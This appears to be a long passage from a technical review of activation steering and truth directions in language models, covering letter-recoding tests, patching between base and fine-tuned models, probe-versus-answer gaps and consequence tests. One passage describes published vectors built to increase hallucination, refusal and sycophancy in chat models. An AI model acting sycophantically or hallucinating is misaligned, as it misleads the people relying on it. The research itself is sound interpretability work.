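Where researchers fit the vector also matters. When Gao and colleagues fitted one at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, the letter effect dropped from 0.218 to 0.004. The meaning effect was also close to zero, so the vector had stopped steering the model. Marks and Tegmark used a similar approach, fitting their vectors on bare statements without answer options. That makes a preference for a particular letter unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a tendency to affirm.

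### When the effect follows the meaning

Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people have rated bad, OK or good, gave the opposite result. Under all five new codes, the meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect. For example, with A for bad, B for good and C for OK, the meaning effect was 0.196 in probability and the letter effect was 0.102.

The choice of layer may be as good an explanation for the Social Chemistry result as the subject matter. Gao and colleagues steered at different layers in this experiment, around the middle of the model for Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When they varied the layer on NormBank, the meaning effect was also slightly larger at the halfway point, and the letter effect overtook it in later layers. Jang and colleagues saw the same shift with depth.

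On a third dataset, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under every new code in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but smaller under every new code in Qwen. A truth vector that passes a recoding test in one model could well fail it in another.

Gao and colleagues increased the meaning effect relative to the letter effect by changing how they built the vector. They fitted one vector under each of the six codes, averaged the six, and rescaled the average to the original length. With this vector, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect in every model except Mistral, where the letter effect was slightly larger. The gain under the fitting code fell from 4.62 to 1.26, close to the 1.0 for meaning in the additive model. Comparing vectors only by their effect under the fitting code would therefore favor the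 original vector, even though the averaged one has a larger meaning effect relative to its letter effect.

### A repair that was a bias on one word

Researchers sometimes steer a model to fix a failure, and pushing it toward the right answer word can look like a fix. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied logic problems in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" conflicts with "Alice is married to Bob". Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, said "entailment" almost every time, so it got 99.7 percent of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

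They built a vector from the difference between activations in successful and failed runs, and added it at layer 13 of 16. Steering only on the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100 percent and changed nothing else. They call this oracle gating because the experimenter uses knowledge of the problem type to decide when to steer. Here the problem type determines the answer, so any strong enough push toward the word "contradiction" would also raise accuracy to 100 percent.

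They then applied the vector to 500 entailment problems. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, and the model answered "contradiction" every time it was wrong. Dropping the gate means scoring both kinds of problem with the vector applied, which the gated test had avoided.

Yuan and Vlachos compared the vector with a plain bias, a constant added to the score of the answer word. On three other reasoning benchmarks, the two gave identical accuracies of 50, 29 and 46 percent. This is only weak evidence that the vector works like a bias, because the steered model answered "contradiction" to every question on all three, and anything that pushed hard enough toward that word would have given the same accuracies. On one of these benchmarks, accuracy fell from 71 to 29 percent because every answer switched.

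Their test of where the vector acts is more convincing. The model wrote out some reasoning before its label. Adding the vector only at the label restored full accuracy on the contradiction problems, while adding it only during the reasoning restored none. So the vector worked by overriding the final word, not by improving the reasoning.

The plain bias also suggests that the model failed partly because its threshold was off. When Yuan and Vlachos added the constant on every problem, the model got all of the contradictions right but lost 5,196 of its roughly 11,400 correct entailments, which is fewer than half. The unsteered model must therefore have distinguished the two to some degree, but its extreme lean toward "entailment" hid this.

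The vector also transferred between models. Yuan and Vlachos fitted a linear map from the activations of the Llama model to those of a Qwen model with nine billion parameters, and used it to convert the vector. Accuracy on the target problems rose from 6.2 to 96.6 percent, while a random map had no effect. They conclude that the two models represent answer labels similarly near the output. But the models could also share a representation of contradiction, so the transfer doesn't show whether the vector contains answer labels or contradiction.

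There are several reasons not to generalise from this experiment to truth vectors. The main model is very small by current standards. It always gave the same answer, so it succeeded when that answer was correct and failed when the other was. A vector built from the contrast between successes and failures would therefore almost inevitably encode the answer words. Better data for fitting the vector would reduce this near-perfect aliasing. The second model, Qwen, solved only 45 percent of the entailment problems before steering, so it could not serve as an independent test. The published results are also inconsistent in places. According to the text, steering strengths up to 0.5 were too weak to repair the failure, but the table lists 100 percent accuracy at 0.25 and 0.5.

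Yuan and Vlachos tried A/B and Yes/No labels, but only to check that the model still failed without steering and that new vectors still aligned with the labels. They did not keep a vector fixed and swap which label stood for which answer. The loss of accuracy on entailments is good evidence of a bias toward one answer, and the recovery from steering only at the label is good evidence that this bias acts on the answer word.

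### What "yes" means after a negative question

Another way to change the code is to negate the question, as in "Is it false that Chicago is in Canada?" Negated questions are a little harder than plain ones. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a test of 29 models, accuracy was 71 percent for questions starting "Is it true that" and 58 percent for those starting "Is it false that".

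"Yes" and "no" can be ambiguous answers to a negative question. If someone asks "Do you not agree?", a person who disagrees can answer either "Yes" (that's right, I don't) or "No" (I don't). Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured how language models handle this. They put moral questions about short stories to eight current models in six languages and collected 1.1 million replies. When a reply had to open with yes or no, they classified it both by its opening word and by what the whole sentence asserted. Another model classified the sentences, and native readers agreed with it on 95.5 percent of a sample of 400.

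The opening word and the sentence disagreed in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative questions. Under the usual rule, "yes" affirms the term named in the question, so "yes" to "Do you not agree?" would count as agreement. In English, the models followed this rule 99 percent of the time for "Don't you think X was wrong?" but only 22 percent of the time for "Do you not agree?" and "Do you not oppose?". Individual models' averages for those last two questions ranged from 1 to 50 percent. For questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", the models followed the rule 97 percent of the time in English and 21 percent in Chinese.

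None of these models was steered, but the ambiguity of "yes" would also affect a steering test. Suppose a steered model says "Yes" more often when asked "Is it not true that Chicago is in Canada?" The answer could mean that Chicago is in Canada or that it isn't, so the vector may have pushed the model toward the false claim or away from it. Since the reading varies with the model and the wording, combining several negative questions could make a real effect cancel out, or make a word preference look like a response to meaning.

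Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence, or giving each letter a complete proposition, such as "Z: I oppose what Elsa did" and "W: I support what Elsa did". Judgments read from the letters stayed stable when the question was phrased negatively. A truth-steering test can do the same with "Z: Chicago is in Canada" and "W: Chicago is not in Canada", swapping the letters between trials. This also avoids the words "true", "false", "yes" and "no".

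### Effects that follow the meaning

A vector that passes the recoding test does more than favour a word, but it may still only strengthen a general tendency to affirm. Such a tendency favours whichever letter currently means "true", so it contributes to t, as do agreement, a changed verdict and a changed belief. The bias toward "1" in *The Truth Was Never Gone* also followed the meaning rather than a particular letter, because the letter code changed on every trial.

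Gao and colleagues tested whether vectors that follow the meaning improve the models' judgment. They took pairs of contexts that differ in a single detail, such as the chef and the engineer who cook on the boat, and added the same vector to both. If steering improved judgment, the models should more often rank the chef's cooking as more expected than the engineer's. With the vector averaged over the six codes, the share of pairs ranked correctly was 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points lower than with random vectors, across four ways of expressing the answer. The averaged vector moved both contexts toward the same label, as expected when the same vector is added to both.

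Multiple-choice scores can also mislead about how a steered model behaves when it writes freely. Gao and colleagues tested another team's published vectors, which were intended to increase hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 chat models. They measured the effect on multiple-choice questions and then on open-ended replies, which three other language models scored from 0 to 10 for the relevant behaviour. These scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180 replies.

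| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in open-ended score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.1 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.1 |

The two columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the direction of each change is comparable. The refusal vector passed the recoding test, since swapping the letters A and B left its multiple-choice effect almost unchanged, but the steered models did not refuse any more often when answering in their own words. The sycophancy vector had no reliable positive effect on the multiple-choice questions but made the open-ended replies more sycophantic. A truth vector can be checked in the same way by having the steered model write a paragraph about Chicago and seeing which country it puts the city in.

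## Why a flipped answer can leave the stored facts alone

A model that labels "The city of Chicago is in Canada." TRUE under steering may still write a paragraph that puts the city in Illinois. Steering changes only part of the model's computation, and the part that supplies facts about Chicago may not be affected.

### What an edit can reach

Suppose an experimenter adds a truth vector to the output of layer 14 in a 32-layer model, at the word "Canada" and the full stop after it. If i is the first edited position and ℓ the edited layer, the forward flow of information means that the edit can change the activation at position j and layer k only if

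j ≥ i and k ≥ ℓ

For tokens that come after the edited ones, k must be strictly greater than ℓ.

"Chicago" comes before "Canada", so its activations are the same as in an unsteered run at every layer. The weights that supply the city's country are also unchanged, and the edit does not carry over to a new conversation.

Suppose the question "Which country is Chicago in?" follows the edited statement, with no further steering. The model can get the old fact in two ways. Attention can copy it from the activations at the first "Chicago", or the model can recall it again at the second "Chicago", which it processes with unchanged weights. The edit can't affect that processing up to and including layer 14, so if the model recalls the country by then, the edit can't prevent it.

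Above layer 14, every token of the question can also copy from the edited full stop, and a mark of "true" there could favour "Canada". The architecture doesn't determine whether that mark or the stored fact has more influence on the answer. This argument from how attention works shows that a flipped label can coexist with an intact fact, but not that it always does. Even without steering, having just read that Chicago is in Canada might affect the model's answer, so a fair test asks the same question after the same sentence with and without the edit.

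### Four places to edit

The same reasoning limits what a flipped answer can show, wherever an experimenter makes the edit. Three places in the table roughly match the groups of influential activations that Marks and Tegmark found over the city name, the end of the statement and the answer.

| Place of the edit | What a flipped answer could reflect | What the edit cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| "Chicago" | Different facts attached to this mention, or a different city | The weights, and the early processing of any later "Chicago" |
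| "Canada" and the full stop | A changed verdict on the sentence, more trust in the text, or a readiness to affirm that later tokens pick up | Everything over "Chicago" |
| The question "Is this statement true?" | A verdict that the model forms only when asked, a lower threshold, or a different reading of the question | Everything over the statement |
| The last token before the answer | A preference for one word, a lower threshold or, at a low enough layer, a verdict that forms there | Everything before that token |

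An edit at "Chicago" comes closest to changing a belief about the city, because the label and the answers about currency and border crossing all depend on what the model associates with the name. But adding a truth vector there makes little sense, because the model hasn't read the claim yet. A better edit would replace the activations over "Chicago" with those over "Toronto". This would probably change the model's answers about the city's lake and skyline as well as its country, and it would affect only one mention of the name.

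A flip caused by steering only the last token is the weakest evidence that the model's beliefs changed, because only the remaining layers can use the edit. Steering every token of the prompt also steers the last one, so a flip could still come entirely from that token, as the repair did in Yuan and Vlachos's experiment. Anyone who steers at every token should repeat the run without steering the last one.

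### Truth that a probe can read and the answer misses

Without steering, a model's answers can differ widely from what a probe reads in its activations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the two in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations.

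One of the tests used Marks and Tegmark's negated city statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." There were 748 pairs of a true and a false statement. Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC of the margin:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

With this many pairs, the score can't exceed 4.54. The table shows scores for a probe on the base model's activations just before the answer and for the models' own answers.

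| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probe separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but four of the six used this information poorly or not at all in their answers. The Gemma rows warrant some caution because those two base models put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False".

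Apertus, an open model from a Swiss project, did worse than chance. Its d′ of −0.88 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.27, so a randomly chosen false statement has a higher margin than a randomly chosen true one almost three times out of four. The base model also answered "False" nearly always, but this bias doesn't affect the AUC.

The base models' answers may instead have depended on whether the city and country in a statement belong together, regardless of the word "not". A probe that Laubrock trained on city statements without negation apparently tracked this signal. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, it tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. Laubrock did not test whether the models' answers followed the signal statement by statement.

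In OLMo 2 and Apertus, fine-tuning repaired most or all of the answers while the probe's score stayed at its maximum. A model's answers can therefore change a lot without a change in what a probe can read from it. But a perfect probe score shows only that the information is there, not that the base model had formed a verdict and failed to express it.

### Checking that a lean moves only the criterion

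Scores like these are useful only if d′ stays the same when only the model's lean toward one answer changes. Laubrock tested this on a different task, in which the models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. He told the models in one prompt that 20 percent of the texts in the study were AI-generated, and in another that 80 percent were. The higher figure should make a model answer "AI" more often without helping it tell the texts apart.

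The criterion (c) moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward "AI". In the other 24 it couldn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer in both versions. In the 14 comparisons where no condition was saturated in this way, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ in only 3. So in these models, c and d′ separate a lean toward one answer from the ability to tell the texts apart fairly well, though d′ isn't perfectly stable.

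The size of the shift is a warning for anyone who plots margins before and after steering. For an ideal observer, the change from 20 to 80 percent would add

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

to the log odds of "AI" for every text. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, and by nearly the same amount for every text. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, with large differences between texts. If a plain sentence about base rates can produce such an uneven shift, then an uneven shift under steering isn't by itself evidence that the vector changed the model's view of particular statements.

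### Swapping activations between two versions of a model

To find where in the prompt post-training changed the judgment, Laubrock ran the same prompt through a base model and its fine-tuned version, then replaced one model's activations with the other's at chosen positions and a chosen layer. Marks and Tegmark also used this method, called patching, to search for influential activations, but they patched between two sentences rather than two versions of a model.

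In the authorship task, fine-tuning made the answers worse. On summaries of textbook chapters, it lowered Apertus's d′ from 0.43 to −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, replacing the base model's activations over the text with the fine-tuned model's left d′ at 0.43, but replacing those at the question and answer cue after the text lowered it to −0.42. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's activations over the text left it near chance, at −0.11, while giving it those after the text restored d′ to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By this depth, the whole difference between the models was in the activations after the text. However, −0.42 is well below the fine-tuned model's own −0.04, so mixing activations also introduces errors.

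The text can still matter, but by layer 16 the model has already copied the relevant information to later tokens, so replacing the activations over the text at that layer is too late to change the answer. When Laubrock repeated the swap at lower layers, the text positions carried 22 to 46 percent of the difference in the Apertus base model, but none in OLMo 2 at any layer. For the same reason, a steering vector added to the end of a statement at a late layer may do nothing, even if the model relied on that position a few layers earlier.

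The negated statements show this movement more clearly. Here the prompt gave the question, then the statement, then only an instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". Laubrock inserted activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model and measured how much this closed the gap in d′ between the two versions on 100 pairs of statements.

| Layer of the swap | Swap over the statement | Swap after the statement |
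|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

From layer 20 on, swapping the activations over the statement had no effect, and the last token alone accounted for 89 percent. So as the layers go up, the answer depends first on the activations over the statement, then on those over the answer cue, and then on those at the last token.

In Apertus, by contrast, the swap over the statement never closed more than 23 percent of the gap, but the swap after it closed 96 percent by layer 10. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the instruction and question before the statement accounted for 90 percent of the gap at layer 16. The most effective place for an edit depends on the model, so a result at the end of the statement in one model may not hold in another.

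Laubrock also showed that training can change how a model answers about a text without noticeably changing how it represents the text. Adding 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 raised d′ on separate newspaper texts to 2.18, compared with −0.06 without them. The same training lowered d′ on short chat messages to −0.58, although a probe could still separate the messages about as well as before (1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model). The answers about the chats followed a signal that marks AI-written news but points the wrong way for chats. A probe trained on the activations over the texts in one version of the model worked almost equally well in the other.

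### Steering at the answer position

Laubrock also steered at the last token before the answer, and gives a reason not to take the result as independent evidence. Suppose the margin depends roughly linearly on the activation h at that token:

m(h) = g · h + b

The average margins for true and false statements are then g · μ⁺ + b and g · μ⁻ + b, which differ by g · (μ⁺ − μ⁻). Adding the difference-in-means vector raises the margin of a false statement by exactly this amount. This moves the average false statement to the margin of the average true one, so the steering score measured in margins is 1 whatever μ⁺ − μ⁻ contains.

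As predicted, the effect of one full step along the vector correlated at 0.91 with the gap between the two classes in the unsteered model, across 25 combinations of model, task and layer. In six of the 17 combinations for the authorship task, pushing a text's activation toward "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human", and this effect was larger than that of nearly all the control directions. In those six, the unsteered model already ranked the two classes in the wrong order.

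For the negated statements, Laubrock steered at layer 21 by two standard deviations each way. The table shows how far, on average, a push in the "true" direction moved the margin toward "True".

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.09 | +1.07 |

The two fine-tuned models were the only ones whose answers shifted more when steered along the truth direction than along control directions. A probe could read the truth perfectly in all four models, so a readable truth direction had no detectable effect on the answer until fine-tuning linked it to the answer.

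Marks and Tegmark's scores don't follow from this arithmetic. They made the edit before the question, using a vector they had fitted on a different subject. The vector could move the label only to the extent that attention carried information from the end of the statement to later tokens. Their result is therefore more informative than one from steering at the answer.

### Removing a direction and pushing it

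A direction can contribute to a model's computation without being enough to flip an answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the answer the prompt supports at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models answered correctly 35 to 52.5 percent of the time.

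In Qwen2.5-7B, they then removed the direction from the last token's activation at layer 27, close to the output. They compared the model's next-word probabilities for a prompt and for the same prompt with cause and effect swapped. Removing the direction shrank the difference between the two by 96 percent on 30 pairs of prompts, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

Pushing along the direction by up to two standard deviations changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Ding and Zhang call this a "finite-power null", meaning that their sample and the size of the push were too small to rule out an effect. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because accuracy, unlike the next-word probabilities, changes only when an answer flips. Measuring how strongly the model favored one answer over another would have shown whether the push had any effect.

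Replacing the whole activation at the same place with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers. The rest of the activation must matter as well, though an activation so close to the output may already contain the other question's answer. The evidence is also limited because the samples are small, the experiment isn't about truth directions, and the labels for the direction are partly confounded with question format.

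The answer format mattered more than the steering. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26 percent on ordinary yes-or-no questions and 99 percent when it had to choose between two options, A and B, that spelled out which thing causes which. The model could use the information when choosing between the options but mostly not when answering yes or no, so a flipped yes-or-no answer may be a poor guide to how it would answer in another format.

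### Steering before the question and after it

Even when later tokens can read an edited activation, they don't necessarily use it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own states during a conversation, with questions such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They fitted directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. In one model, Llama 3.2 3B, they steered at different parts of the prompt. The table shows how many points the rating changed between equally strong negative and positive steering.

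| State | Whole prompt | Before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question barely changed three of the four ratings, even though it covered the whole conversation up to that point. The push was strong enough to move the probe's reading of the model's last reply by 9 to 16 times the normal standard deviation. Steering from the question on, which includes the position where the model answers, gave 68 to 104 percent of the full effect.

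The ratings depended mostly on activations that the model computed after the question arrived. Steering at every token would have changed the ratings, which could have been mistaken for evidence that they reflect the model's state during the conversation. The question also changed those activations, moving the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations across the eight models. A question about the length of the last reply moved it by the same amount.

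This experiment is only a loose parallel for truth directions, because it covers one small model and ratings of mood-like states, and the effect on wellbeing was no larger than that of some random directions. The question also asks about "right now", so the model has little need to attend to earlier tokens. A question about whether the previous sentence is true refers back to that sentence, so the answer should be more sensitive to edits to its tokens. Questions about which country Chicago is in, or which currency to bring, should fall somewhere in between, since the model can answer them without attending to the sentence.

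### A changed verdict is still a change in the model

Someone who takes steering as evidence about belief could accept all of this and still object that the edit changed something the model represents. Marks and Tegmark fitted their vector on bare statements and added it several tokens before the label, so it is unlikely to be just a preference for the word "TRUE".

The OLMo 2 result supports this objection. Swapping in the fine-tuned model's activations over the statement alone was enough for the base model's upper layers to produce mostly correct answers. This also worked when the statement came before the question, where the swap at layer 12 closed 75 percent of the gap. So in at least one model, fine-tuning changed how the model encodes a negated sentence before any question about it arrives, and later layers use that encoding.

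The objection is a good argument against the idea that steering only changes a word preference, but it supports a changed verdict rather than a changed belief. A proofreader who ticks the wrong box beside a sentence about Chicago will mislead anyone who relies on the mark, but may never look at it when asked for directions to the city. Similarly, the steered model may answer which country Chicago is in without using the changed verdict.

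Laubrock's swap also replaced whole activations, whereas a truth vector changes them along a single direction. That direction may represent trust in the text or a readiness to affirm, rather than a judgment that the statement is true or false.

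## Whether later computation uses the edited value

Checking what a model computes from an edited activation can help show what that activation represents. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 7, and an edit makes it answer 12 when the next instruction is "add 3". The edit may have changed the total to 9, or it may only have made "12" a more likely answer. If the instruction is changed to "double it", a total of 9 would lead to 18, while a push toward "12" would still produce 12.

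For a truth direction, this means asking questions whose answers depend on the edited statement. The answers should follow from the new value, and some should be ones that a general push toward "true" or "yes" would make less likely.

### A puzzle with known consequences

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this kind of test on a puzzle where every step has one correct result. The puzzle has eight states, each combining one of four regions with one of two phases. Moves change the state. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order.

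One version uses quaternions, which extend the ordinary numbers with the symbols i, j and k. The eight states are 1, i, j, k and their negatives, so the symbol gives the region and the sign in effect gives the phase. Each move multiplies the state by i, j or one of their negatives. Starting from 1, multiplying by i and then by j gives ji = −k, while multiplying by j and then by i gives ij = k, so the order of these two moves changes the phase but not the region. The other version uses the eight symmetries of a square, where the order of a quarter turn and a flip also changes the result.

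Shih and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move. They gave it a correct list of states up to some point and edited the activation at the token for the current phase, in layer 12 of 28. The edit moved the activation from the average for the current state toward the average for the same region with the opposite phase. They did not change the text, which still showed the old phase.

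If the model computes from the edited activation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80 percent of items in the quaternion version and 91 percent in the square version. The same kind of edit along random directions produced the outcome expected from the edited state only about 2 percent of the time.

Two further tests check whether the edit supplied a state rather than an answer. The move-swap test keeps the edited state the same but changes the next move, which changes the correct next phase. An edit that only pushed the model toward one phase would give the same answer after both moves. In the conflicting-continuation test, the replacement activation comes from a real run that was in the opposite phase. That run's next phase differs from the one the current move should produce, so if the activation carried the run's next answer, the model would copy it.

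| Test | Quaternion version | Square version | Result if the model ignored the edited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next phase follows from the edited state | 80% | 91% | About 2% |
| Next phase changes correctly when the move changes | 79% | 84% | 50% |
| Next phase follows the current move, not the other run's continuation | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Next phase follows from the edited state, with the model writing its own list | 66% | 90% | Near 0% |
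| Final answer follows from the edited state, with the model writing its own list | 72% | 85% | Near 0% |

Shih and colleagues report the move-swap result as a gap between the right phase and the wrong one, 0.57 and 0.68. These gaps correspond to the percentages in the second row. The last two rows cover only runs in which the model's own list was correct up to the edit, which were 46 percent of runs in the quaternion version and 77 percent in the square version. The main results were at least as strong in a second model, Mistral-7B, where the next phase followed the edited state 93 and 94 percent of the time.

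Of the 3,584 directions, one was enough for the effect in the quaternion version and two in the square version. In the square version, the direction along which the activations varied most didn't work by itself, but adding a second direction restored the effect.

The same edit had no useful effect in the original Qwen model, or in a copy trained on the same puzzles to write only the final state. A probe could read the phase perfectly at the edited token in all three models, since the letter appears in the text. But in the quaternion version, the original model and the final-state copy showed little sign of working out the next phase. Training on the intermediate states seems to have created both the stored value and the calculation that uses it.

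The experiment shows that a small edit can change a state and that a model can then compute from the changed state. This is limited evidence about truth directions, because training created that state and the task doesn't involve factual truth. A model that learned where Chicago is from ordinary text may not store the answer in one place that it uses for every later question.

### Vectors that change the answer without setting a state

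Shih and colleagues then examined function vectors, steering vectors that make a model carry out a task such as translation. To build one, they ran the model on prompts with worked examples of the task, found the attention heads (the separate units within each attention layer) that contributed most to the right answer, and averaged those heads' outputs. They tested the vector on prompts with shuffled examples, such as "dog → gato" and "cat → perro", where it should restore correct translation.

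In the quaternion puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next phase on 64 percent of new items, not much less often than the direct edit did. But only 6 to 13 percent of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the phase, so the two edits changed the activation in mostly different ways. Later layers might still convert one change into the other, so this doesn't show that the function vector failed to set the phase.

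Shih and colleagues asked a weaker question about ordinary language tasks, because these have no known next move. If a function vector works by recreating the activation the model would have with correct examples, then copying in that activation should work equally well, and so should a vector of the same size as the natural change. They measured how much each edit raised the right answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 means the edit had as much effect as copying in the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer.

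| Edit at the last token of the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector shrunk to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation, copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| A different task's vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

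The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the matching one. Shih and colleagues also added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting the vector removed its effect unless they did so late in the network, so the model had apparently not turned the added vector into a lasting state of its own.

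Marks and Tegmark scaled their truth vector to the natural gap between true and false statements, but they added it at several consecutive layers. Because each layer passes on most of what it receives, seven additions, as in the toolkit that reproduced their result, could produce a total shift several times larger than the natural gap. It would be worth testing whether a single addition the size of that gap still flips the label.

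Another of Shih and colleagues' experiments resembles the swapped letters in "Changing the answer words". The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the score of label 0 relative to label 1 when label 0 marks the correct answer, and g₁ the effect on the same score when label 1 does. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

As with t and l in the letter test, S follows the correct answer and T stays with a particular label. A vector that represented "the correct answer" would have a positive S, but S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. For Qwen, this gives g₀ = −1.41 and g₁ = −0.78, so the vector favoured label 1 under both assignments, and more strongly when label 1 was wrong.

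The negative values don't come from a failure to follow the instructions. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93 percent of pairs and Llama on 70 percent, and S became more negative when Shih and colleagues kept only the pairs the models had solved. But there is no obvious reason for a past-tense vector to point to the correct label. The test suits a truth vector better, because such a vector is supposed to represent something close to correctness.

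### Moving a premise toward "false"

In the experiment closest to a consequence test for factual statements, Schouten and colleagues moved a premise along a truth direction. They used school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. The prompt gave the question, then premises such as "December is during the winter for New York", each marked "correct", then a proposed answer. The premises support "December" and contradict "June".

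They pushed Llama-2-13B's activations toward "false" in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" after each premise and at the full stop that follows. They then used a probe to score how true the proposed answer looked from the model's activations. The score fell by at most about ten percentage points for answers that the premises support, and it rose for answers that the premises contradict.

A uniform push toward "false" can't produce this pattern, because it would lower both readings. If the edit had simply carried over from the premise to the later tokens, both readings should also have moved in the same direction. The edit's effect depended on how the premise and the answer were related, so later layers must have combined the two.

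The pattern could also arise if the edit only made the premises harder to use. Without any premises, the average reading was about 0.5 for both supported and contradicted answers. For one of the probes on this model, affirmed premises moved it to 0.86 for supported answers and 0.17 for contradicted ones, so making the premises harder to use would move both readings back toward 0.5. Three fitted directions of equal length had effects of different sizes, which suggests that the direction matters, but a random direction of the same length would be a better control.

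The edit was made at the word "correct", which is the prompt's label for the premise, so pushing it toward "false" may have much the same effect as replacing the word with "incorrect". When Schouten and colleagues made that replacement, the same probe's average readings became 0.58 for supported answers and 0.42 for contradicted ones. A ten-point fall from 0.86 is about a third of the drop to 0.58. So the edit may have changed whether the model accepts what the prompt asserts, without changing its own view of winter in New York.

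The outcome was also a probe reading along the direction used for the edit, and the experiment didn't measure whether the model chose a different answer. A probe reading can change a lot without a change in behaviour. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to decide whether to move a file that may be locked. Replacing the words about the lock in the model's written reasoning with their opposite cut the score for "locked" in Qwen3-8B from 8.8 to 2.5. This made the command to move the file more probable, but the model still never moved the locked file.

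Later layers can also undo an edit before it has any consequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers steered a model's internal estimate of the hidden process generating a sequence, using edits chosen to leave the next-token prediction unchanged. Later layers largely reversed edits made in the first half of the network, while edits made in the second half mostly persisted. So if a consequence test fails at one layer, the experimenter should try it at others before concluding that the model doesn't use the direction.

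### Steering a model to take back an answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured what models do after giving a wrong answer rather than what a probe reads. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, like Hillary Clinton. They kept only answers that the model contradicted when asked about the person's birthplace or profession in a separate conversation. They then let the model continue from each answer to see whether it would withdraw it. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 26 percent of these answers, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 11 percent, and OLMo 2 7B withdrew 13 percent.

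The steering vector was the difference in means between correct and incorrect answers to unrelated trivia questions. Yang and Jia added or subtracted it only at the last token of the answer. Pushing toward "true" nearly eliminated retractions. Pushing toward "false" raised the retraction rate above 70 percent in all three models.

The published precision and recall on this set of questions, where half the answers are right and half are wrong, give the rate for each kind:

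| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn, no steering | Wrong answers withdrawn, steered toward "false" | Right answers withdrawn, no steering | Right answers withdrawn, steered toward "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 93% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 84% | 1% | 82% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13% | 76% | 0.2% | 70% |

Steering made the models much more likely to retract their answers, but less selective about which ones. They retracted right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Llama's d′ fell from about 1.26 to 0.33, counting a retracted wrong answer as a hit and a retracted right answer as a false alarm.

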